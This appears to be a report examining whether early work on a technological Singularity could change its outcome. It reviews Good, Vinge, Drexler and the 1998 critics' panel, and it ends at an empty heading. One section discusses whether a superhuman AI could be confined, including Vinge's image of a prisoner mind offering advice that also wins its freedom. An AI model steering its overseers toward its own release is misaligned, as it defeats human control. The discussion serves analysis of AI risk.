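# Whether Thinking About a Singularity in Advance Can Change Its Outcome

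## The Singularity, hard and soft takeoffs, and what it means to change the outcome

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change in human affairs that would follow. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term and held that people living before the Singularity cannot foresee in detail what comes after it. Some writers expect the transition to take years, others expect days, and many doubt it will happen. People have been writing about how to handle it since at least 1959. In this report, early work includes any analysis, recommendations, technical research or monitoring done before the transition begins.

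It is hardest to see how early work, such as a report written twenty years before, could make a difference if the transition is fast. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said a fast transition might take less than 100 hours (a little over four days). Few legislatures can pass a law in that time, and nobody can train an engineer.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark concerns how technology in general changes human life, and does not mention machine minds or any other superhuman intelligence.

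Irving John Good, a British statistician, supplied a mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, reasoned that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will clearly follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, develops the idea fully. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough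 to tell them how to keep it under control. Anyone who hopes to influence the outcome has to start from that proviso, but later writers do not always repeat it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), for example, quotes the passage without it in *The Singularity*.

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) treated Good's runaway as central but allowed more ways of reaching it. Superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in a person connected closely enough to a machine, or in a person whom biologists had improved. Vinge used the term intelligence amplification (IA) for the paths that raise human intellectual ability rather than build a separate machine mind. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about normal progress. Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of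 the Singularity, and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Writers on the Singularity talk so much about speed that this distinction is easy to miss. Five years later, answering a panel of critics, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues, and it would produce kinds of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. His claim doesn't require anything to become infinite, and he described a near-vertical rise in the rate of progress as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He agreed with one critic that even very advanced nanotechnology would not lead to a Singularity without superintelligence, because the design problems would grow too complex and progress would level off.

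The economist Robin Hanson, who had assembled the panel, found this thin definition exasperating. In an email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come with superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speeds were not part of the concept. The complaint is fair, but this report needs a definition that leaves speed open so that we can ask the same question about both a fast and a slow Singularity.

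Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity." In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences; in the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity; and in what he calls the core sense, a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge's meaning fits none of these exactly. A network and its users might become superhumanly intelligent without any machine designing its successor. Vinge would call that a Singularity, but it would not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. "Singularity" and "intelligence explosion" therefore have different meanings below.

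### Hard, soft or not at all

Vinge told Finney and colleagues that, for planning purposes, he divided the future into three cases: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise). In his 2005 talk, he described a soft takeoff as one where the complete transition takes years and people may dispute exactly when it began and ended. He named the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as writers who picture it this way. A hard takeoff takes a very short time, perhaps under 100 hours, and comes "without obvious precursors". His example was Greg Bear's science fiction story "Blood Music".

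Other writers draw the boundary differently. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI risk, separates hard from soft by speed alone and does not mention precursors. Chalmers does not use either label. He allows decades for the step from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and decades more for the step from there to superintelligence. He adds that years would not be unreasonable, and that some people would say days for the second step.

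The label also depends on when one starts the clock. Chalmers describes a machine that needs two years of its own subjective time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, with every successor able to do the same. The first generation takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months, so that the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In principle, infinitely many generations fit into those four years, though Chalmers adds that physical limits would stop the process at some point. The time left after *n* generations is 4/2ⁿ years, which is about 68 hours after the ninth generation. By then the machines run 512 times as fast as the first one did and are about 2.4 times as intelligent, on whatever scale gives the 10 per cent a meaning. An observer who had followed the process from the first machine would report a four-year transition, which sounds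 like a soft takeoff. One who noticed the same process only at the ninth generation would report a transition of less than three days.

In September 1998, Vinge ranked the case of no Singularity second, behind a very hard takeoff, because software might not keep pace with hardware. He imagined a law, half in jest, under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then raise that maximum by the same amount, so decades of exponential growth in computing would produce slow, steady improvement and no runaway. He said that he was not asserting the law as true and had no measure of "effectiveness". The visible sign of such a world would be the failure of one large software project after another.

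A Singularity might also be stopped by what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The reason it fails to arrive affects how much credit early work deserves. If software reaches a limit, that work deserves none, but if people could have built superhuman minds and chose not to, earlier arguments may have influenced that choice.

### Speed and notice

Vinge defines a hard takeoff as both short and without warning, but these two properties need not go together. One of the hard takeoffs he lists in his 2005 talk is the side effect of a random, innocent experiment, which would have both. Another is the climax of a military arms race, which he had sketched in his 1998 replies. Two states run programmes to create a superhuman intellect, each spying on the other and convinced that the first to succeed wins for good. In the final hours of the race, both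 take very large risks. This transition would also be short, but both governments would have expected it since they started their programmes.

The opposite combination, slow and unnoticed, is less dramatic and perhaps easier to believe. Vinge warned that IA could emerge unnoticed from research that did not seem relevant. He also recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought that one version of the Singularity, in which humanity and its technology merge into a single larger organism, had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 email discussion, seriously argued something similar. He held that firms, held together by money, writing and law, already make things that no single mind can grasp, so the Singularity has either already happened or is under way.

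The chance to act depends on warning time, which is the interval between an indicator (a measurable sign that a transition is approaching or under way) becoming clear and the last moment when action could still matter. Warning time is different from the length of the takeoff. A four-day takeoff can come with ten years of warning if the signs are plain and people read them, while a four-year takeoff can come with none if the choices that determine its result are made before the first clear sign. A general expectation that the transition will happen some day is not a warning. The twenty-year-old report can provide that expectation, along with advice on what to do and what to watch for, but somebody else has to notice that the time has come.

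### What would count as a difference

Early work changes the outcome if things go differently from how they would have gone without it. A forecast can come true without changing anything. A recommendation can persuade one company to hold back without changing the result, because a rival goes ahead instead. A technical discovery may arrive only a year sooner than it would have anyway, in which case it matters only as much as having it a year earlier. Early work can also cause harm, which is called backfire. For example, a vivid warning might attract people to build what it describes. Nobody can observe the world in which the early work never happened, so every claim that it succeeded or failed rests on some other comparison.

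Thinking about a singularity in advance could change its outcome in four ways, and Good had touched on three of them by 1965. The first is timing. Good's 1965 essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early; people who want delay are also trying to change the timing. The second is who builds it. Good (1962) thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. The third is design. In his 1959 lecture, Good said the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The fourth is the readiness of institutions. Forethought's more recent *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists matters that people would have to settle quickly, such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources beyond Earth. Forethought argues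 that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for the long deliberation and the trial and error on which existing institutions rely.

These routes depend on warning time in different ways. For example, suppose a laboratory's machine begins to improve itself on a Monday morning, the signs are clear by that evening, and nothing anyone does after Friday will change the outcome.

With four days' warning, delay is possible if somebody already has the authority and the means to switch the machine off, because four days is too little time to agree on who should have them. It is also too late to change who builds the machine. A treaty or a funding decision ten years earlier might have done that, but the news on Monday evening can do little except make a rival hurry. A safer design method worked out twenty years ago helps if the builders used it, and it would help just as much without any warning.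 A government ministry with an emergency plan does need the warning, because it can act on Tuesday only if it learns on Monday that the moment has come. With four years' warning, states could negotiate a pause, the builders could try another design, and the ministry could write its plan from scratch. They could also weigh the old report against advice from people who know far more than anyone did when it was written, which is the case for deferring the problem to those later people.

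Several kinds of evidence bear on whether early work can change the outcome. The original arguments come from Vinge and from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who held that foresight could decide how powerful technologies turn out. These arguments explain how preparation is supposed to work but do not show that it does. If the philosophical objections succeed, they establish that nobody is in a position to know the right action, and the practical evidence would hardly matter. Simple models compare working now with waiting, and their results are only as reliable as their inputs.

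Earlier attempts to prepare for dangerous technologies offer real cases with known outcomes, though none involved anything more intelligent than the people preparing. Early writing about superhuman AI is closer to the subject. Readers can check its predictions against events and trace whom it influenced, including people the writers would rather not have influenced. Measurements of AI progress can show whether the indicators move early enough to give useful warning. Some AI developers have also made if-then commitments, in which they promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or danger appears. Several of these commitments have now come due, and what the developers did next is the closest available test of whether people follow through on a decision made in advance.

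## What Vinge and Drexler argued about preparing

Vinge believed that nobody could stop a Singularity, but that what people did beforehand might affect how it went. He returned to the question of whether preparation could help several times between 1993 and 2010, and his answer increasingly depended on how fast the change would be. Drexler, who came to the subject from molecular engineering, had more confidence in preparation because he thought engineers could work out much of what a future technology would do before anyone had the tools to build it.

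### An avalanche and a nudge

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that if a Singularity can happen, it will, even if all the world's governments understand the threat and are terrified of it. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

The argument depends on the strong assumption that at least one capable builder will carry on under any ban. It also does not address delay. A ban could last twenty years before somebody broke it without contradicting anything Vinge said, and those years could be very valuable to people who used them to prepare.

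Later in the same essay, Vinge argued that people still have some influence because they start the process, and small things set off even the largest avalanche. He wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so can make events less hostile than they might have been. But he added that, as with avalanches, it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

These two claims limit each other. If competition defeats every rule that puts its followers at a disadvantage, the only nudges that last are the ones people would accept for their own reasons. Vinge never put it that way, but it explains why he turned to intelligence amplification as a remedy. His sentence about the right nudge ends in a colon that introduces his discussion of it.

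The intelligence amplification (IA) projects Vinge listed don't require anyone to give anything up. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, and software that would make a committee think better than its members do separately. He thought people vastly underestimated the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He remarked that interfaces that free the user from sitting in one place fit known economic advantages so well that plenty of people were already working on them.

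Vinge also thought IA was very likely an easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI, because it starts with human beings, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. IA would also let people take part in the change instead of watching it. But he did not conclude that it was safe. He had hoped the discussion would turn up some clearly safer approaches, and ended up sure only that the proposals might give people more options. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" whose members still carried millions of years of evolved aggression, and that a creature designed from scratch might turn out kinder.

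### How speed came into the argument

Vinge's 1993 essay has no separate advice for fast and slow transitions. He drew that distinction in 1998, when he set out three cases and also bet on particular mechanisms. In the email discussion that Finney and colleagues preserve, he ranked first a very hard takeoff arising from "fine-grained distribution", meaning enormous numbers of small networked processors built into ordinary objects. The failure of software came second, and intelligence amplification (IA) tied for third with the gradual merging of humanity and its technology. He gave no probabilities and called the exercise foolish.

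In the same message he observed that IA might be slow to develop but explosive once it happened. This fits poorly with his later advice to use IA to avoid a hard takeoff.

Vinge said most about planning in comments he added to his 1993 essay in 2003. He wrote that whether "foresight and good planning" can make any difference may depend on the kind of takeoff. He defined a hard takeoff as one lasting a few hundred hours and thought it would be very hard to plan for. A soft takeoff would last decades, perhaps more than a century, and he thought it much better suited to planning and careful experiment.

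His 2005 definitions shortened both the hard and the soft transition. A five-year transition is soft under the 2005 definitions but neither hard nor soft under the 2003 ones. He also became less optimistic about planning for a soft transition. He had considered it much more open to planning than a hard one when he defined it as taking decades, but when he redefined it as taking years, he said only that there might be time to plan.

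### Scenarios, and trying for a soft takeoff

In April 2005, Vinge (2005) opened a talk to USENIX, an association of people who work on computer systems, with advice on avoiding foolish futurology. He told listeners not to trust any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. Instead, they should work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs that one of them is coming true. As an example, he mentioned the founders of GBN (Global Business Network, a scenario consulting firm) and the future of oil prices. He told his audience to admit that scenarios do not cover every surprise, but said they allow more flexibility than relying on one vision.

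He then described four scenarios. In one, computing collapses because the world depends on semiconductors that can all fail together. In another, hardware stops improving and programmers work with old software forever. The other two are the Singularity and a state in which computers enforce the law everywhere.

To prepare for a collapse, Vinge proposed that society encourage hobbyists who build electronics without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation even if they saved relatively few lives. He had no equally definite proposal for the Singularity, but said a soft takeoff might leave time to plan and to create good feeling with the new entities. The difference is understandable, because anyone can foresee that the survivors of a collapse will be ordinary people who need radios, while the most important actors after a Singularity would be, on his own account, beyond human understanding.

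In the same talk he described what he called a treacherous psychological blind spot. People are happy to ignore a catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify if the behaviour that carries it brings ever greater rewards. He was talking about dependence on embedded chips, but the description applies equally well to the competition that, in 1993, he had expected to make the Singularity inevitable. This blind spot would hinder preparation however slowly the change came.

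Vinge was gloomier that September. He compared a hard takeoff to a natural disaster, with early signs like those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and called it "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". He still asked what people could do to make the bad versions less likely. He proposed trying for a soft takeoff through intelligence amplification (IA), since he thought there were very good arguments that banning research is futile.

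One of Vinge's reasons was that thousands of researchers already worked on intelligence amplification (IA), many of whom never thought about the Singularity. He also argued that researchers with amplified minds might keep up with events as the runaway approached, and that IA and the Internet together would let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and give advice. Vinge conceded that this might not slow the transition, but thought it might give people some considered control over it.

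IA might make the transition longer, or it might let people do more in the time they have, and this advice doesn't distinguish between the two. To illustrate the second effect, suppose a takeoff lasts 100 hours and a team has tools that let its members work ten times as fast as usual. They would get through 1,000 hours of ordinary work, or about six weeks of thinking round the clock. That is enough to examine a design and argue about it, which nobody could do properly in four days. But if the machines the team is studying have also become ten times as fast, the tools give the team no net gain.

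Vinge also reported an objection from a friend, Mike Gannis, and accepted it. Gannis argued that humans have inherited violent tendencies, so machines designed afresh might be much less destructive than humans who had made themselves superhuman. To reduce the danger, Vinge suggested strongly encouraging public research into IA, because nobody can ban secret military research, and sharing the benefits with as many people as possible. Both suggestions concern who gets superhuman ability first, and people can act on them without knowing what that ability will be like.

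### What he thought planning could not do

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) told the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, that its aim conflicted with his forecast of a Singularity. He argued that long-term thinking is "an impractical thing in a Singularity future" because events after a Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. But if the Singularity never comes, he said, planning beyond the next fifty years could have great practical importance.

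He spent the rest of the talk on the possibility that no Singularity happens, and his advice became specific. He wanted the cost of reaching space to fall by at least a factor of ten, self-supporting settlements off the Earth, and research into extending human life, partly because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care what happens then. He warned that a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War was very plausible. His advice for this case is fuller than for either of the other two in his 1998 scheme.

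Vinge also said in the talk that scenario planning is a weaker guide than broad experience, where people have it. A person cannot work out the risks of a diet from his or her own life, but researchers can do so with the Framingham study, which has followed the health of thousands of people over decades. Humanity has only one history to study, though settlements in space might in time provide dozens to compare. Vinge was discussing dangers such as nuclear war and environmental change, but the difficulty is worse for a Singularity, since nobody has lived through one.

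*Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after Vinge's death, includes an edited transcript of an interview from 31 March 2008. In it, Vinge said that if the transition takes years, what humanity does is clearly important to the outcome. But he hesitated to talk about planning, because nobody knows which things are the most dangerous or can see the web of cause and effect that determines "what is dangerous when". Knowing only that something terrible is possible could paralyse some people and turn others into fanatics for suppression.

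He expected suppression to fail because the technology would survive among the military and certain elites, and the planning would fall to self-appointed experts, who he said are often "self-selected for incompetence". He wanted to involve as much of humanity as possible instead. Hundreds of millions of people were online by then, nearly all of them well-meaning and many well educated, and he considered them collectively wiser than any elite. He included free markets in this approach because people use them to vote with their own resources.

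When Orban asked about speed, Vinge recalled the Slammer worm, malicious software that, as he remembered the studies, had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about twenty minutes. He used it to show how quickly something superhuman might bootstrap itself over a network. The network he trusted to bring millions of people into the discussion could therefore also carry a runaway far faster than they could discuss it, a difficulty he did not take up. Wide participation suits a soft takeoff, or the years before a hard one. It also does little about the ignorance he had just described, because nobody in a large public has seen a Singularity either, even if some of them may notice local dangers that a committee misses.

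Vinge returned to the fast case that June in an essay for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reported that he thought the Singularity would probably be a hard takeoff, but in the passage it quotes, he gives grounds only for the "possibility" of one. He had told Orban that most of his friends thought such a fast change was terribly unlikely, and that he found it less implausible than they did. Ten years earlier a very hard takeoff had been at the top of his list, so he had either lost some confidence in it or stopped making such predictions.

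The hard takeoff in that essay starts with deliberate research. A group is exploring the possibilities of its own general theory when one experiment finally works, and the world changes within hours. This group is easier to prepare than the innocent experimenters of his 2005 talk, who wouldn't take precautions over an experiment that looked innocent. It can treat every experiment as the one that might succeed and have its precautions ready each time.

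In notes for a conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) distinguished the world after a Singularity from the run-up to it, which clears up some of the confusion in his earlier statements. He thought people knew no more about the world after a Singularity than they had in 1993. On whether they knew more about the run-up, which should be a more tractable question, his answer was "maybe 'yes'". He added that humans and their near-term enhancements are a kind of first mover, able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them.

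The avalanche metaphor returns in the same notes with a different meaning. In 1993 it stood for a large event with a small trigger that people might choose. In 2003 it stood for an event that is hard to plan for, and in 2005 for one whose warning signs nobody can read. By 2010 it stood for the research itself, with hundreds of thousands of people advancing along several paths at once, many unaware that they were part of it. In that version, a small intervention has less effect, because if many routes lead to superhuman intelligence, diverting one does not change much.

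### The symptoms he told people to watch for

In essays and talks spread over fifteen years, Vinge proposed one set of signs that a Singularity is approaching and another that it is failing to arrive.

| Sign | What it suggests | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher-level jobs, and truly productive work belongs to an ever smaller elite | Approach | Vinge, 1993 |
| Ideas spread faster, and even radical ones soon become commonplace | Approach | Vinge, 1993 |
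| Science-fiction writers, and then other creative workers, find that they cannot picture the near future | Approach | Vinge, 1993 |
| Fewer and fewer tasks remain that only people can do | Approach | Vinge, 2008 |
| Large software projects and methods borrowed from biology make progress, or fail to | Approach if they progress, failure if not | Vinge, 2003 |
| Software grows more bloated and delivers less | Failure | Vinge, 2005 |
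| Projects fail so badly that the only option is to walk away | Failure | Vinge, 2007 |
| Demand for better hardware falls, and improvement slows with no physical barrier in sight | Failure | Vinge, 2007 |
| Research into materials stagnates, while data storage is among the last things to stop improving | Failure | Vinge, 2007 |

The signs of failure are better constructed than the other set because they form a chain. Programmers cannot exploit more powerful hardware, so customers stop paying for it. Manufacturers then slow down, and scientists lose the new generations of computers their research depends on. An observer could check whether these things happen in that order. Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking what had happened to the Singularity.

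The signs of approach are looser, since Vinge gave no threshold for any of them and said little about how to respond to one. To support his claim that ideas would spread faster, he recalled that they had once taken decades to reach the wider culture and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The sign that fewer tasks are left to humans comes from Robin Hanson's metaphor, in which the tasks that only people can do were once a continent and are now an archipelago in a rising sea. This sign is the easiest to measure, because one can list those tasks and check which ones machines can now do.

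None of the signs shows when the Singularity will come. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by that range in 2003 and 2010. But he had based it largely on the trend in hardware, and researchers disagreed about how far hardware had to go. At a workshop on thinking machines in 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap closes in about fifteen years and the second in about fifty. The majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years.

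Vinge also expected the event that sets off the Singularity to surprise people, perhaps including the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. This is hard to reconcile with a list of symptoms unless the symptoms appear earlier. On that reading, a hard takeoff "without obvious precursors" can follow many years of visible approach. People could then use the signs to see that they should have their preparations finished, but not to decide when to act.

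### Whether his views fit together

Vinge thought the likeliest Singularity was one that nobody could plan for, but he still recommended planning. These positions are consistent, because planning that achieves nothing in a hard takeoff can still be worth doing in case there is a soft one, or no Singularity at all. His 2007 remark about long-term thinking is also consistent with his advice, because it concerns the world after the Singularity, while the advice mostly concerns the years before it.

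Vinge's argument against suppression implies that early choices can alter the outcome of a Singularity, even an unpreventable one. He argued that suppression would drive the technology towards the military and the elites. If so, a policy decision made in advance would change who builds superhuman intelligence, though for the worse.

The weak point is IA, which Vinge offered as a way towards a soft takeoff. He had also said that IA might be explosive, that it could emerge unnoticed from research nobody thought relevant, and that it would put superhuman power into the hands of an aggressive species. In 1993 he also said that IA projects would advance people towards the Singularity. If he was right that nobody can see which developments are dangerous, he had no good grounds for ranking IA among the safer ones. A more modest proposal survives this objection, which is to increase the number of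 people who understand what is going on and the number of options they have. That could be sensible even for people who do not know what the right nudge is, though it is not yet a plan.

### Drexler and designing ahead

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) is about nanotechnology, which he described as making materials and machines by placing molecules precisely. The book centers on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build a vast range of structures, including copies of itself. Drexler expected assemblers to transform medicine, manufacturing and war. He also expected advanced AI, and thought each technology would speed up the other.

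The book's case for preparation begins by distinguishing two kinds of prediction. Nobody can predict the content of future scientific knowledge, because anyone who could state it today would already have it. But engineers can use known physics to show that a certain kind of machine would work, even when nobody yet has the tools to make it. They cannot predict when it will be built, since that depends on money, luck and other people's decisions.

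Drexler seems to have been careful in public about predicting when nanotechnology would arrive. In the 1998 discussion recorded by Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Drexler had privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon it would come and how fast things would then change, but had never, to Hanson's knowledge, defended them publicly. Vinge, by contrast, publicly named the years in which he expected a singularity. Drexler's account of what is possible is more useful for most preparation than Vinge's dates. A government that knows a self-copying machine is possible can think about defences without knowing the decade, although it needs to know the decade to decide how much to spend this year.

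This distinction underlies the practice that Drexler called designing ahead. Engineers can design and simulate molecular machines on computers before assemblers exist, so that the designs are ready when the tools arrive.

Designing ahead would make a breakthrough more abrupt. Suppose a device takes ten years to design and one year to build once the tools exist. If engineers start designing it on the day the first assembler works, the device appears eleven years later, and people have had a decade to anticipate it. If they finished the design beforehand, it appears after one year. The ten years of design work then happen before the breakthrough, when fewer people are paying attention.

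Whether designing ahead leaves the world better prepared depends on which devices people design. If a weapon and the defence against it each take ten years to design, and engineers have designed both ahead, the two arrive together. If they have designed only the weapon, everyone else faces ten dangerous years before the defence is ready. Published designs for defences may also teach attackers something, which would be a case of backfire. Designing ahead shortens the takeoff but lets people do the useful work calmly beforehand, so the trade-off favours only those who have done that work.

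Drexler's two great fears were machines that copy themselves out of control and states made so powerful by the new technology that, in Vinge's paraphrase, they might decide they no longer needed citizens. Like Vinge, he doubted that suppressing the technology worldwide would work, because competitors would carry on. He hoped instead that cautious groups, above all co-operating democracies, would reach the breakthrough first, handle the early assemblers under tight restrictions, and use their lead to build protective systems before dangerous devices became widespread. He called these systems active shields and compared them to an immune system.

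This strategy depends heavily on how far ahead the cautious groups are. A five-year lead would let them use some of that time to build shields. If they are only five weeks ahead, they have to choose between building shields and staying ahead, and Vinge's argument about competition implies that they will choose to stay ahead.

Preparation also requires people to agree on what is true, and the last part of the book deals with that. Drexler developed the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's proposal for a court for scientific disputes into what he called fact forums. Experts on opposing sides state their main factual claims and question one another in front of a neutral referee. The forum then publishes what they agree on and what they still dispute, and leaves policy choices to others. Drexler also hoped for a worldwide system of linked electronic text that would let readers immediately find criticisms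 of a claim they came upon.

Both proposals serve much the same purpose as Vinge's trust in the online public, but they include a method for a large number of people to reach an answer. Both would have to be set up in advance. Nobody could convene a fact forum during a 100-hour takeoff, but an official might well use the findings of one that had finished its work the year before.

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote this sort of preparation, and it later produced guidelines for nanotechnology. Drexler does not seem to have said directly whether thinking beforehand can alter a Singularity, so the view that it can is an inference from *Engines of Creation*. The inference is fair for hardware, where physical law fixes a great deal in advance, but weaker for superhuman minds. An engineer in 1986 could calculate how strong a molecular machine part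 would be, but had no comparable theory for predicting what a mind more intelligent than any human would try to do.

Drexler's later work reduces the need for such a theory. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he questioned the picture of a single machine that rewrites itself and pursues its own aims. He argued that AI can speed up AI research through many separate systems that each do a limited job, such as proposing a design, testing it or looking for faults. The technology as a whole then improves recursively without any individual system needing to be a self-improving agent. Drexler accepted that somebody might still build a general agent with lasting goals, but thought people could have the benefits of superhuman ability without one, through a broad range of AI services. Since 2024 he has continued the theme in AI Prospects,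 a series of essays that includes *Preparing to Pivot*.

If Drexler is right, people can prepare more than Vinge supposed. They can decide which tasks to hand over to AI systems, what each system may do, and who checks the result, and they can practise all of this with weaker systems first. A fast transition would still be possible, because automated research could move very quickly, but the people in charge would have procedures they had already used.

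### Whether people could confine a superhuman system

In 1993 Vinge and Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming soon and that it threatened the human status quo, but they disagreed about what people could do with it. As Vinge described Drexler's position, people could constrain superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, then safely examine and use what they produced. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

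Drexler's position is attractive because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An engineer who could not have designed a bridge may still be able to calculate whether it will stand. If people can check enough of what a superhuman system produces, they can benefit from its intelligence without trusting its intentions.

Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that also happened to lead to freedom. This prisoner is only a human mind running fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. A mind superior in kind would be even harder to confine. To illustrate the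 difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

In this example, the danger comes from the advice, which is the reason for having the prisoner. The masters are safe if they ignore it, but they gain nothing. If they act on advice they cannot fully check, they have already let the prisoner affect the world. Drexler's argument about checking works for a bridge, but much less well for a plan to reform an economy, because the plan's faults might not show for years.

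Vinge also cited competition as an argument against relying on rules built into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that rivals would prefer the more capable and more dangerous model. If he was right, work on confinement could succeed technically and still fail, because the people who most needed it would not use it.

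Both of Vinge's objections rest on assumptions that Drexler's 2019 report rejects. Vinge's prisoner is one continuous mind that wants to get out and has years to plan its escape. A system that does one limited job and then stops may have neither the wish nor the time to escape, and other systems can check its work. On competition, Drexler argued that customers mostly want particular jobs done well, so limits on a system's task and resources can be part of a good product. Vinge's objection still applies wherever a system with wide freedom and lasting goals does better than a collection of limited ones, for instance in running a company or a war. If limited systems can match it there, early work on how to build and check them gives developers something they would choose anyway. If they cannot, developers will be under pressure to discard that work when it is most needed.

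## Objections that nobody can know or choose the right action

Vinge and Drexler disagreed about how much preparation could achieve, but both assumed that people can tell good preparation from bad and then act on it. Some critics deny this because they think nobody can understand the world after a Singularity, or foresee the long-term effects of any action. Others think competition will override whatever anyone recommends, or that the subject distracts from problems people already have.

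### Planning for a world nobody can understand

Vinge compared humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. If he was right, people cannot understand what happens after a Singularity, so they cannot plan for it.

The 1998 panel argued most about whether superhumans would be unknowable. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson reports that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Drexler, Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians email list for two weeks that September. Vinge remarked that people usually doubted that machines could equal human minds, but this group mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable.

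Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, and that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to speculate anyway. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge replied that he liked such speculation himself, and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death".

The best reply to the objection comes from Hal Finney, a programmer whose message opens the selection by Finney and colleagues. He was answering the common claim that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect, and that insects understand nothing about us. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so the comparison proves little until one finds something insects do that corresponds to understanding. He suggested prediction, because an insect's instincts contain a rough model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers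 and avoid predators. Finney thought this model works about as well on humans as on everything else. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who want to catch them, and lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans for a very long time. By analogy, people might correctly predict a few simple things about superhumans even if they can't understand most of what superhumans think.

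Finney's argument shows that prediction can succeed without much understanding, but it is less reassuring about planning. Fleas have succeeded only in the sense that they still exist as a species, which is a low standard for a plan. Insects also acquired their instincts over many generations in which those with worse instincts died, and people will get no such practice with superhumans. Even those instincts fail when humans do something new, such as inventing an insecticide.

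Hanson instead replied that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer. He still intuitively favoured strong unknowability, but had come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman is no deeper than a human mind and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. He was more confident of a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress has been so far.

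Hanson's reply works better for a soft takeoff, or for study that people finish before a takeoff begins. An explanation that takes an intelligent person a month to follow is no use during a takeoff that lasts 100 hours.

Vinge's later distinction between the world after a Singularity and the run-up to it also weakens the objection, because most early work concerns the run-up. People can decide whether to test a machine on an isolated computer without picturing the society it might build. But they do need some opinion about what follows, such as that a machine is more likely to leave humans alive if its makers tried to give it some concern for them. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom told Hanson's panel, if nobody could know anything about the later world, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well.

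The objection therefore works against detailed plans for life after a Singularity, but not against rough comparisons between ways of approaching one, unless the strong version of unknowability is true.

### Effects nobody can foresee

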